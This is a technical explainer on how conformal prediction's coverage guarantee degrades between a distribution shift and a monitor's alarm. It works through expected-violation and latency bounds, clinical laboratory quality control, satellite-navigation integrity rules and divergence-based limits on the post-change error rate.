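# How much a statistical safety guarantee loses before a distribution-shift alarm

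## What happens to the guarantee between a change and its alarm

A statistical safety guarantee is a limit, derived from data, on how often a system will fail in some stated way. Typically, it might state that a model's prediction interval will contain the true value at least 90% of the time. Engineers like such guarantees because modern machine-learning models are hard to analyse from the inside, and these guarantees require only a measurement of how far the model's predictions missed on past data. However, the data that the system meets in use must resemble that past data. When a camera lens clouds over, or a hospital begins to treat a different population, this condition is broken and the limit may no longer hold.

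Many systems run a monitor that compares incoming data with the old data and raises an alarm when they differ. The monitor takes time to gather enough evidence, and the system keeps making decisions in the meantime. How much the guarantee loses depends on how many decisions the system makes between the change and the alarm, and how often they are wrong.

### The promise and its premise

Split conformal prediction is a convenient model case, because its guarantee is exact and its proof is short. It puts an error margin around the output of any predictive model. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), for instance, applies it to the radiation doses that a model predicts in radiotherapy planning. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the procedure:

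1. Take a trained model and n labelled examples that played no part in its training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each example a score that grows as the model's prediction fits the true value worse. The simplest score is the distance between the two.
3. Choose an error level α, sort the scores, and take as the threshold the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, report every value whose score would not exceed the threshold. With the simplest score, this is the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

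The guarantee, called marginal coverage, is that the reported set contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

The proof needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score only if its rank is 91 or higher, which has probability 10 in 100 (ties can only lower this probability). The argument does not depend on the model's quality, so a poor model gets the same coverage but with wide intervals.

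A violation is a decision step on which the guaranteed property fails, here meaning the true value falls outside its interval. The nominal rate, e0, is the violation probability per step that the guarantee allows while its assumptions hold. Here e0 = 0.1.

This rate is an average over inputs, so it gives no assurance about any particular kind of patient or road. It is also an average over calibration sets, and *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) points out that the size of the calibration set governs how stable the achieved coverage is from one set to the next. For independent scores without ties, coverage around 90% has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration scores and about 0.3 points with 9,999. If a system keeps one calibration set for its whole working life, that set's deviation from average coverage, in either direction,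 affects every step. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that violations are independent across steps when each new example joins the data used for the next prediction, but they caution that this result may not hold when every step uses the same set.

Other kinds of guarantee also assume that the distribution never changes. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that choose a decision threshold so that the expected loss stays below a set level with high probability. Engineers compute this threshold once and then use it indefinitely.

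### What a shift does to the promise

Most shifts have ordinary causes. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) lists a hospital replacing an imaging scanner, a camera lens degrading, and changes over time in the questions people ask a language model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that developers of an autonomous system specify an operational design domain, the conditions for which they designed it, and that safety claims hold only inside that domain. Its examples of a shift include a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

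A distribution shift harms conformal prediction because the threshold stays at its calibrated value while the scores change. Violations become more frequent if the scores rise, and the intervals are wider than they need to be if the scores fall. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) illustrates both cases with a changing mixture of easy and hard data, where more hard cases push coverage below the target and more easy ones push it above.

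In **Example A**, which later calculations reuse, the scores follow a standard normal distribution before the change. A violation is a score above 1.2816, which has probability 0.1 before the change, so e0 = 0.1. The change shifts the mean of the scores by m and leaves their spread the same. The post-change rate p1, the probability of a violation at each step after the change, is then the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.2816 − m. It is 0.119 for m = 0.1, 0.389 for m = 1, and 0.011 for m = −1. This could describe a demand forecast whose intervals miss one time in ten before the change. Each miss does a little harm, so the number of misses is what matters.

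The post-change rate p1 can vary widely between models, even over the same months. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks to 90% coverage on data from February to July 2020, then tested them on data from after July, deeper into the COVID-19 pandemic. Averaged over 50 training runs, coverage fell by 77.1 percentage points on the worst task and by 0.1 on the sales-office task. So p1 depends on what the model relies on as well as on the period.

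A failure this large may not be visible in the output. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) moved chronic kidney disease models from one dataset to another, the MIMIC hospital records, and found coverage of 0.22 to 0.25 against a target of 0.90. One of the models, a logistic regression, still returned a single definite answer for every patient, and roughly three quarters of those answers were wrong. Both studies compare fixed datasets, so they measure the harm per step after a change but cannot show how long a live system would have run before anyone noticed.

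Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a self-correcting threshold that rises a little after each violation and falls a little after each success. For bounded scores, the long-run share of violations settles at the target whatever the data do. But this guarantee covers only the long run, so it allows a burst of violations just after a change if periods with fewer violations follow. With a fixed step size, the threshold never stops swinging between covering nearly everything and covering nearly nothing, even when the data distribution does not change. The rule also needs the true value after every step, which many systems never get. When the next hundred decisions matter, a monitor that can trigger a change of behaviour is the more natural tool.

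### Why the alarm comes late

A sequential monitor updates a statistic after each step and raises an alarm the first time it crosses a set level. Liu and colleagues compare the statistic to the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets, at fair or worse odds, against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. While that hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. An operator who tolerates a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm can therefore set the alarm level at 100. After a change, the bets start making money, but the wealth takes a number of steps to reach that level.

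The guarantee weakens between the onset of a change and the alarm. The onset is the first step at which the data follow the changed distribution, and the alarm is the step at which the monitor declares a change. The N exposed steps run from the onset to the alarm, inclusive.

Example A shows why the monitor cannot simply react at once. Suppose it raises an alarm after a given number of violations in a row, with independent steps and a fresh count at the onset:

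| Alarm after | Average steps to a false alarm, if nothing changes | Average exposed steps, if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 violation | 10 | 2.6 |
| 2 violations in a row | 110 | 9.2 |
| 3 violations in a row | 1,110 | 26 |

An alarm that goes off at the first violation comes quickly after a change, but it also goes off about every ten steps when nothing has changed, because the nominal violation rate is 0.1. Each additional violation the rule requires makes false alarms about ten times rarer and lengthens the exposure about threefold. Better rules, of which the best known is CUSUM, accumulate evidence over many steps and waste less of the data, but they still have to trade fewer false alarms for longer exposure.

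*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the same trade-off between delay and false alarms, using CUSUM on a change too small to spot by eye. The simulated observations are standard normal until step 500, when the mean moves to 0.1. With the alarm level at 2, the procedure detects the change after 60 samples. Lowering the level to 1 would shorten the delay, but the procedure then raises a false alarm at step 112. These numbers come from a single simulated run and would differ in another. A delay of 60 samples is about two months for a daily measurement and one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second.

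False alarms are worth avoiding because people have to act on them. Timans and colleagues give the examples of a stopped production line and a refused loan. An operator who gets too many false alarms will probably start to ignore the monitor. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, calls a detector that raises alarms too readily "trigger-happy" and contrasts it with one that avoids false alarms so strictly that it takes a long time to detect a change.

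Liu and colleagues prove that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed level, some delay is unavoidable, even for a monitor that knows the distributions before and after the change exactly. This unavoidable delay grows slowly with the time the system has run normally before the change, which is a problem because systems tend to run normally for a long time before a sensor wears out.

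### From onset to fallback

After the alarm, the system switches to its fallback, a simpler or more cautious behaviour such as wider intervals, a lower speed, or human review of each case. The table shows one possible run of Example A, with m = 1 and an alarm after three violations in a row.

| Steps | Data | Behaviour | Violation rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | as in calibration | normal | e0 = 0.1 |
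| 501 (onset) to 526 (alarm) | changed | normal | p1 = 0.389 |
| 527 onwards | changed | fallback | that of the fallback |

Here N = 26. Exposures of that average length bring about ten violations, where the nominal rate would have produced between two and three.

Both end points count because of the order of events within a step. In the setting of Timans and colleagues, the system receives an input, makes its decision, and only then learns the true value and the loss. The decision at the onset step comes before the monitor has any evidence from that step, so even a perfect monitor leaves one exposed step. Xie and colleagues leave the onset step out of the delay, while Lorden's original definition includes it, so mixing the two definitions gives a count that is off by one.

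Late labels lengthen the exposure. If true values arrive a hundred steps after the decisions, a monitor that counts violations raises its alarm about a hundred steps later than it otherwise would. A slow handover to the fallback also lengthens the exposure, after the alarm. If the alarm comes before any change, no steps are exposed, but the system loses whatever it gives up by running on its fallback.

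The abrupt change at step 501 is an idealisation. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes the same pattern for a single abrupt change. The coverage error is zero before the change and jumps when it happens, and the accumulated error then grows linearly until it crosses the detection level. The paper also covers smooth and oscillating shifts, for which a comparison with one fixed starting point can miss the drift entirely.

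**Example B** has the same timeline but much higher stakes. The nominal rate is one violation in a million steps, the post-change rate is one in a thousand, and the mission lasts 10,000 steps. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system might be such a case, since a single violation may be a catastrophe and the average matters little. The post-change rate is assumed here; in a real system, someone would have to justify it by limiting how large the shift can be. If nothing changes, the expected number of violations over the whole mission is 0.01, so the chance of any violation is about 1%. After a change, ten exposed steps add the same expected number of violations as 10,000 normal steps. If the change came at the first step and no alarm followed, the expected number would be ten, and at least one violation would be almost certain.

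Violations are also useless as evidence in Example B, because the first one occurs on average a thousand steps after the change and is the event the monitor exists to prevent. The monitor has to use other evidence, such as the inputs or the model's confidence, to raise its alarm before the first violation.

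## Choosing which loss to bound

Loss is best measured by the number of misses for the demand forecast in Example A, and by the chance of any violation for the collision-avoidance system in Example B. An engineer has to choose the measure before calculating anything, because one measure can be small while another is large.

### Four measures of the same exposure

Let V be the number of violations on the N exposed steps. The table applies four measures to Example A, with m = 1 and an alarm after three violations in a row, which gives an average exposure of 26 steps.

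| Measure of loss | When it fits | Value in Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of violations | Many small harms that add up | 10.2 |
| Probability of at least one | A single violation may be a catastrophe | 1 |
| Probability of more than 20 | Harm is tolerable up to a fixed budget | 0.10 |
| Cost that grows by 2% with each exposed step | Delay makes each further step worse | 49 (26 without the growth) |

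The expected number suits an operator who will meet many changes, over the years or across a fleet, and who pays roughly the average each time. Some of those violations would have happened anyway. Subtracting e0 for each exposed step leaves the excess violations, here 10.2 − 2.6 = 7.6. (Cumulative coverage regret, a measure from the conformal prediction literature, adds up the size of the same gap over a whole run.)

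The probability of at least one violation is 1 because the alarm requires three violations. This monitor would be useless in a system where one violation is fatal, however good its average is.

A budget suits a warehouse whose spare stock can absorb 20 missed forecasts. An average of ten misses is well within that budget, but about one exposure in ten exceeds it.

The classical theory of change detection uses a loss that is linear in the delay, so the second step of delay adds as much as the two-hundredth. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes Albert Shiryaev's formulation, in which the change begins at a random time with a known geometric distribution. The aim is to minimise the average delay while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a limit.

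Some harms compound instead. Veeravalli and Banerjee list the onset of an epidemic among the changes people want to detect, and an undetected epidemic infects more people each day. In 1998 H. Vincent Poor studied a penalty that grows exponentially with the delay. In a simple version, the first exposed step adds 1 to the penalty, the second adds r, the third adds r², and so on, with r greater than 1.

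This loss depends heavily on rare long delays. In Example A, its expected value is 49 when r = 1.02 but infinite when r = 1.05, though the average exposure is 26 steps in both cases. A bound on the average delay is therefore no use for this kind of loss. Under the three-in-a-row rule, an exposure that has already lasted a long time has about a 96% chance of lasting another step. Long exposures thus become about 4% rarer with each extra step, while at r = 1.05 the loss grows by 5%. A finite mission keeps the expected loss finite, but its value then depends mainly on the mission's length.

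### Why expected violations equal rate times exposure

For the expected number of violations there is an exact formula. It needs two conditions:

- On each step after the change, the probability of a violation given everything that happened before that step is p1.
- Whether the system is still exposed on a step depends only on what happened before that step.

The timeline of the previous section satisfies the second condition, because the system decides first and the monitor updates afterwards. Number the steps from the onset as 1, 2, 3 and so on. The derivation then takes four steps:

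1. Write V as a sum over all steps t, where a step contributes 1 if it is exposed and has a violation, and 0 otherwise.
2. Fix the past up to step t. This settles whether step t is exposed. If it is, its expected contribution is p1, and if not, its contribution is 0.
3. Average over all possible pasts. The expected contribution of step t is p1 times the probability that step t is exposed.
4. Add up the steps. The probabilities of being exposed sum to the expected number of exposed steps.

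The result is

E[V] = p1 × E[N].

The formula holds even when the violations themselves trigger the alarm, so that every exposure ends in a violation. A violation can end the exposure only from the next step onwards, so it cannot affect whether its own step counts. The simplest such monitor raises its alarm at the first violation. V is then always 1, and the average exposure is 1/p1, or 2.6 steps in Example A, so the product of p1 and the average exposure is also 1. With the three-in-a-row rule, the last three steps are always violations, and violations are correspondingly less frequent in the steps before them. The product is still exact, at 0.389 × 26.1 = 10.2.

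This is related to Wald's identity, which Veeravalli and Banerjee state for sums of independent, identically distributed terms that end at a stopping time, a time determined by the observations so far. The version above allows the monitor's signals to depend on one another in any way, provided the violation probability given the past stays at p1. If that probability is only known to be at most p1, the product is an upper bound. If each violation adds a loss of K, each exposed step adds p1 × K on average, which justifies using a loss that is linear in the delay when p1 is constant.

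Like Xie and colleagues, Veeravalli and Banerjee leave the onset step out of the delay. Putting their delay into the formula unchanged would give 0.61 violations for the monitor that stops at the first violation, but the true number is 1. Moustakides (2008, *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*) dates the change from the last normal step, so his delay equals N.

Moustakides also compares three ways of averaging the delay. Shiryaev's averages over a known distribution of onsets, Moshe Pollak's takes the worst onset, and Lorden's takes the worst onset together with the worst history before it. Pollak's and Lorden's are therefore more pessimistic, but Moustakides argues that Lorden's suits most problems, because the other two assume that the onset does not depend on the earlier observations. A sensor that wears out faster under heavy use breaks this assumption. The formula holds for each onset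 and each history separately, so multiplying p1 by Lorden's worst-case expected delay bounds the expected violations whatever triggered the change.

### When the rate depends on the history

If the probability of a violation depends on the past, the expected number of violations is the expected sum of those probabilities over the exposed steps. Multiplying an average rate by an average exposure can then overestimate or underestimate this number.

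Suppose a change is equally likely to be mild, with a violation rate of 0.02, or severe, with a rate of 0.4. The average rate on each step after the change is 0.21. Compare a monitor that raises its alarm at the first violation with one that watches the model's confidence, in a case where the model stays confident under the severe change:

| Alarm at | Average exposure, mild change | Average exposure, severe change | Average rate × average exposure | True expected violations |
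|---|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | 50 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Low confidence | 10 | 100 | 11.6 | 20.1 |

The confidence monitor is the dangerous case, because the product is little more than half the true figure. If this system has run for 50 steps without an alarm, the change is probably severe, so the violation probability given the past is close to 0.4 rather than 0.21. The average rate is correct for each step considered alone, but too low for the steps the system reaches without an alarm.

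One safe repair is to use the highest rate that any history allows, which gives 0.4 × 55 = 22. The other is to treat each kind of change separately, since the rate is constant within each kind. The formula then gives 0.2 violations for the mild change and 40 for the severe one. Reporting 40 requires no assumption about how often severe changes occur.

Split conformal prediction can have the same problem when one calibration set serves every step. All the violations then depend on the same threshold, and a run of early violations is evidence that the threshold is too low. The p1 in the formula should be the rate for the threshold actually in use, or an upper limit on that rate.

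The other condition fails when a monitor can inspect the current input and stop before the system acts on it. If all violations come from blurred images and the monitor blocks every blurred image, the steps that go ahead have no violations, so p1 times the number of those steps overestimates the violations. If the monitor instead blocks unusual but harmless images, the remaining steps have a violation rate above p1, and the product underestimates the violations.

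### Two bounds on the chance of any violation

For Example B the useful quantity is the probability that V is at least 1. V is a whole number, so this probability cannot exceed the expected value of V. This gives the **mean-delay bound**:

P(at least one violation) ≤ p1 × E[N].

With p1 = 0.001 and an average exposure of ten steps, the bound is 1%. It requires only the conditions of the formula above and a finite average exposure. In Example A the bound is 10.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

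The **latency bound** uses a different fact about the monitor. A latency L is a number of steps that the exposure exceeds with probability at most δ, whatever the onset. If a violation occurs during the exposure, then either the exposure lasted more than L steps or there was a violation somewhere in the first L steps after the onset. For independent steps, the chance of no violation in L steps is (1 − p1) to the power L. Adding the two probabilities gives

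P(at least one violation) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − p1)^L.

The second term covers all of the first L steps, including those that would have come after an early alarm, so the alarm and the violations may be correlated here too. The bound needs only that the violation probability given the past never exceeds p1, which is weaker than independence. If p1 is only an average over pasts, L × p1 can replace the second term.

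Neither bound is always tighter. The table uses p1 = 0.001, as in Example B, with a change at the first step and two hypothetical monitors. One has a 10% chance of raising its alarm on each step. The other has a 99.9% chance of raising its alarm on the tenth step and otherwise misses the change.

| Monitor | Mission length | Mean-delay bound | Latency bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance on each step | 10,000 steps | 1.0% | 5.3% (L = 44) |
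| Tenth step or never | 10,000 steps | 2.0% | 1.1% (L = 10) |
| Tenth step or never | 1,000,000 steps | over 100% | 1.1% (L = 10) |

For the monitor with a constant 10% chance, and violations independent of the alarm, the true probability of a violation is 0.99%, so the mean-delay bound is almost exact. The latency bound is loose because it uses an exposure of 44 steps, when most exposures are much shorter. For the other monitor, the rare missed change adds so many steps to the average that it accounts for most of the mean-delay bound. The latency bound adds 0.1% for that case, however long the mission lasts.

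Both bounds extend to a budget of k violations. The chance of more than k violations is at most p1 × E[N] / (k + 1). In Example A, with a budget of 20, this bound is 48%, while the true probability is 10%. The latency version replaces the second term with the binomial probability of more than k violations in L independent steps.

### Clinical laboratories: unreliable results before a fault is caught

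Clinical laboratories already design their monitoring around expected violations. An analyser processes patients' samples one after another, and staff periodically run control samples with known values. If a fault develops between checks, the analyser may produce wrong results until a check catches it. *The impact of QC frequency on patient results* (Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin, 2008) compares two laboratories that run identical control procedures every morning, one testing 100 patients a day and the other 200. A serious fault at midday spoils 50 results in the first laboratory and 100 in the second.

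Their measure, E(Nu), is the added probability of an unacceptable error times the average number of results reported during the fault. A result is unacceptable when its error exceeds a set limit, the total allowable error. In this report's terms, E(Nu) is the excess violations, (p1 − e0) × E[N], with each patient result counted as one step.

*Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* (Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in common use. Curtis Parvin and his co-workers count final unreliable results, those that the laboratory has released and is unlikely to identify and correct later. Max E(Nuf) is the largest expected number of these results over all sizes of fault, and the usual target is below one.

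The maximum matters because medium-sized faults do the most damage when a laboratory holds results back until the next check passes. The table shows this for a test whose allowable error is 4 standard deviations of its normal measurement error. The laboratory runs one control after every 100 patients and stops if the control is more than 3 standard deviations off.

| Size of fault (standard deviations) | Added probability of an unacceptable result | Average results released during the fault | Expected unreliable results |
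|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013 | 4,241 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 488 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.159 | 75 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 10.9 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.841 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The loss peaks at about 12.7, for a fault of 2.6 standard deviations. It is proportional to the number of patients between checks, so keeping the peak below one allows only about seven. Here the decision to release a result depends on a check made after that result, so the condition about the past fails. The product is still correct because the errors in the control samples are independent of those in the patients' samples.

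A more precise test or a stricter control rule allows much longer intervals between checks. Lukić and Ignjatović (2022), in *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan*, set the maximum to 1 and used an online calculator to find the interval for ten tests in a small Belgrade laboratory. With one control and a limit of 2.5 standard deviations, the interval was 1,000 patients for the liver enzyme AST and 17 for sodium. In an example from Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin, reducing the standard deviations on the two control levels from 0.13 and 0.18 to 0.11 and 0.15 lengthens the interval from 57 patients to 394.

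Costa-Pallaruelo and colleagues, and Lukić and Ignjatović, describe the target as ensuring that no more than one wrong result goes out. This overstates the target, which limits only an average. If the number of unreliable results followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, two or more would go out in 26% of faults. The target also gives no useful bound on the chance that at least one goes out, because the mean-delay bound on that chance is close to 100% at that target.

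The method also depends on a constant p1. In *Precision quality control*, Schmidt, Moore and colleagues (2023) point out that Parvin's model assumes that once an analyser shifts, it stays in that state until a check catches the fault. They doubt this, because an analyser that can drift away from its correct state can presumably drift further. Under Parvin's assumption, they found that the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults had an implausible peak at certain control limits. When they allowed further shifts, missed faults fell steadily as false alarms rose, as one would expect.

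### Satellite navigation: integrity risk with a time to alert

Aviation uses a probability and a deadline. Aircraft that navigate by satellite can use an augmentation system, such as Europe's EGNOS, which corrects the satellite signals and warns the pilot when they are unreliable. *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) explains the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Integrity risk is the probability that, over a given period, the system provides an out-of-tolerance signal without warning the user. The time to alert is how long the system has to give the warning.

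| Operation | Integrity risk limit | Time to alert | Horizontal alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route (least demanding case) | 1 in 10 million per hour | 5 minutes | 4 nautical miles |
| Category I precision approach | 2 in 10 million per approach | 6 seconds | 40 metres |

The six-second limit is still in use. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* divides it into 5.2 seconds for the augmentation system and 0.8 seconds for the cockpit display. For EGNOS landing approaches with vertical guidance, the European Space Agency lists a time to alert below six seconds and a limit of 2 in 10 million per approach. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) says the service is meant for uses where lives could be in danger if accuracy fell below its limits and users were not warned within the specified time.

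The ICAO rule for the system's designers resembles the latency bound. Roturier and colleagues quote it as a probability below 2 in 10 million, during any approach, of an out-of-tolerance condition lasting longer than 5.2 consecutive seconds, so L is 5.2 seconds. Shorter errors do not count, so the rule has nothing like the second term of the latency bound. This makes sense if an aircraft cannot come to harm in so short a time, which is consistent with the much longer deadline en route, where the aircraft has miles of room. Example B could not use such a rule, because a single violation there may be fatal on the first exposed step.

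The limit also includes the chance that a fault occurs, whereas Max E(Nuf) assumes that one has occurred. Roturier and colleagues divide the integrity requirement by the probability of a fault to get the monitor's permitted probability of missing one. If ground equipment failed in one approach in 10,000, for instance, and its share of the allowed risk were 1 in 10 million, the monitor could miss at most one failure in 1,000. The calculation depends on the estimate of how often faults occur, and for a distribution shift in a machine-learning system there may be no record from which to estimate this.

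## Bounding the violation rate after the change

Every bound in the previous section depends on the post-change violation rate p1, which an engineer cannot measure in advance because the changed data do not exist yet. Engineers usually assume a maximum distance the distribution can move and calculate a limit on p1 from it. That limit depends heavily on how they measure distance, especially when violations are rare.

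### Limits that add to the nominal rate

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Assume that it is at most d between the data before and after the change. A violation is an event with probability at most e0 before the change, so its probability afterwards can be at most d higher:

p1 ≤ e0 + d.

In Example A, a mean shift of 0.5 raises the violation rate from 0.1 to 0.217. The total variation between the two score distributions is 0.197, so the bound is 0.297. The bound is too high because the two distributions differ most in the probability of a score above 0.25, while violations start only at 1.28.

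In conformal prediction, a violation is always a score above some threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest difference in the probability of such an event under the two distributions, so it can replace d in the bound. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) similarly defines the coverage gap as the difference between the two cumulative distributions at the threshold.

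The KS distance is at most the total variation, and the two are equal for the mean shift in Example A. If the standard deviation of the scores grows from 1 to 1.5 instead, the total variation is 0.194, which gives a bound of 0.294, and the KS distance is 0.097, which gives a bound of 0.197. The true violation rate is 0.196.

These bounds apply to a fixed threshold. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) prove in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* that split conformal prediction's coverage, averaged over calibration sets, falls by at most the KS distance if the scores are independent and continuous and the calibration scores share one distribution. An earlier bound by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues allowed a loss of about twice the total variation distance.

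The two approaches can give greatly different bounds. In one of Paul and Kuchibhotla's examples, the calibration scores sit at fixed, evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and the new score is uniform on the same range. The total variation distance between each calibration score and the new score is 1, so the earlier bound allows any loss of coverage. As a group, however, the calibration scores match the new distribution almost perfectly. With 1,000 of them, a slightly widened interval with a 90% target still has at least 89.85% coverage.

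### Limits that multiply the nominal rate

The likelihood ratio of an outcome is how many times more probable it is after the change than before (for continuous data, the ratio of the densities). Assume that it is at most R for every outcome. The new probability of a violation is the sum, over all outcomes that count as violations, of the old probability times the ratio. No ratio exceeds R and the old probabilities sum to at most e0, so

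p1 ≤ R × e0.

Example B, where e0 is one in a million, shows how much the choice of limit matters:

| Assumed limit | Largest p1 | p1 relative to e0 | Mean-delay bound for ten exposed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.05 | 0.050001 | about 50,000 times | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio of 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 times | 1% |

A total-variation limit of 0.05 lets up to 5% of the probability move anywhere, and in the worst case all of it becomes violations. Another 5% is tolerable for a demand forecast that already misses one time in ten, but disastrous for a collision-avoidance system. To guarantee a p1 of one in a thousand in Example B, the total variation would have to be below 0.001. The KS distance has the same weakness.

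A likelihood-ratio limit of 1,000 still allows a total variation distance of up to 0.999, so the data could look almost entirely different after the change. The limit only prevents the data from concentrating on outcomes that used to be rare. For rare violations, the useful assumption is therefore a limit on how much more common the dangerous outcomes can become, whatever happens to the rest of the data.

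The bound applies only if the ratio never exceeds some finite R. If the changed data contain anything that was impossible before, such as a type of obstacle that never appeared in calibration, no such R exists. Even the mean shift in Example A has no finite R, because the ratio keeps growing as the score increases. Only the average ratio over the violations matters for p1, and it is 2.17 for a mean shift of 0.5, but an engineer can rarely justify a limit on that average without already knowing p1.

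### Divergence limits and robust conformal prediction

An f-divergence is a more flexible measure. It applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the likelihood ratio and averages the result over the old distribution. Taking f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation, f(t) = t ln t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives a chi-squared divergence. The KL divergence also governs how quickly a monitor can detect the change.

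Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, work out the worst case over an f-divergence ball, meaning every distribution whose divergence from the old one is at most a limit ρ. The calculation rests on a fact called the data-processing inequality: summarising the data can never increase a divergence. An engineer can therefore reduce each step to two outcomes, violation or no violation, and p1 is at most the largest z that satisfies

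e0 f(z/e0) + (1 − e0) f((1 − z)/(1 − e0)) ≤ ρ.

A computer solves this in an instant by binary search. For the chi-squared divergence there is a closed form, p1 ≤ e0 + √(2ρ e0(1 − e0)). (Cauchois and colleagues print their version of this formula next to f(t) = (t − 1)², but the factor of 2 belongs to the f with the ½.)

The next table applies these limits to the same mean shift of 0.5, with normal scores as in Example A. In the last column, the scores are the same but the threshold is higher, at 4.753, which gives a nominal rate of one in a million.

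| Measure | Value for this shift | Bound on p1 if e0 = 0.1 | Bound on p1 if e0 = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.197 | 0.297 | 0.197 |
| KL divergence | 0.125 | 0.278 | 0.0145 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.142 | 0.260 | 0.00053 |
| True rate | | 0.217 | 0.0000105 |

At a nominal rate of 0.1, the choice of divergence makes little difference to the bound. At a nominal rate of one in a million, the bounds range from about 50 to 19,000 times the true rate. The chi-squared divergence gives the tightest bound because it squares the likelihood ratio, so a shift that makes a rare event a thousand times more common uses up much of the allowed divergence.

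Cauchois and colleagues use the calculation in reverse. Their robust conformal prediction raises the threshold before any change so that coverage stays on target for every distribution in the ball. In Example A, with a chi-squared limit of 0.142 and a target rate of 0.1, the threshold rises from 1.28 to 2.02. This makes the intervals 57% wider on every step, including those before any change.

If the shift exceeds the assumed limit, the protection weakens gradually. With twice the assumed divergence, the rate in this example could reach 0.132. But with a total-variation limit of 0.197, the method has no finite threshold for a 10% target, because the shift alone could produce more violations than the target allows.

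A single limit on inputs and true values together also wastes information, because it does not separate a change in the inputs from a change in how the true value depends on them. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) proposes treating the two separately, which gives more efficient prediction sets. An engineer can often measure a change in the inputs, such as more night-time images, without any true values, and then needs to assume a limit only on the change in how the true value depends on the inputs.

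### Runtime verification with an assumed limit

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, apply robust conformal prediction to machines that engineers design in a simulator and then use in the real world. They write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for properties over time, such as an aircraft staying above 60 feet throughout a manoeuvre. Each trajectory has a margin, which is positive if it meets the requirement and larger the more comfortably it does so. Their direct method works as follows:

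1. Collect simulated trajectories and train a model to predict the rest of a trajectory from its beginning.
2. For each calibration trajectory, record how far the predicted margin exceeds the true one. This is the score.
3. Assume a limit ε on the f-divergence between real and simulated trajectories. By the data-processing inequality, the same limit holds for the scores.
4. Choose the robust threshold for a failure probability δ.
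5. During operation, subtract this threshold from the predicted margin. If the result is positive, the real trajectory meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ.

The experiments use δ = 0.2 throughout. In an F-16 example, the standard deviation of the noise in the recorded height rises from 3 to 3.5 feet, and the assumed total-variation limit is 0.142. To allow for this shift, the robust version sets its threshold near the 94th percentile of the scores instead of the 80th. Over 50 repetitions with 100 test flights each, the robust version reached the 80% target, and the version that ignores the shift did not.

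They also simulated a robot arm carrying a box past a human inspector, and moved the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre in each direction. The limits were 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for a more interpretable version that checks each part of the requirement separately.

Zhao and colleagues got these limits from the changed data. They sampled trajectories from both distributions, estimated the densities of the scores, and computed the total variation between them. They explain that this estimate is only for validating the algorithms and that ε is a tuning parameter in practice. The experiments therefore show that the method works when the limit is right, but not how an engineer would find that limit before the change. The limit must also be small, because with total variation the method gives no information once ε reaches δ.

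### Limits per step and limits per trajectory

In the F-16 example, the total variation between the two noise levels is only 0.07 at any single time step, but about 0.74 over the 106 time steps of a whole flight. A limit that covered whole trajectories would exceed δ and leave the guarantee empty. The value of 0.142 works because it describes the scores, which discard most of the difference between the noise levels.

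A limit per trajectory is strong when it holds because it covers any event in the mission. If the total variation between entire missions in Example B were at most 0.05, the chance of any violation would be at most 6%, even without a monitor. If the 0.05 limit applied to each step instead, the chance of a violation within ten exposed steps could be 40%.

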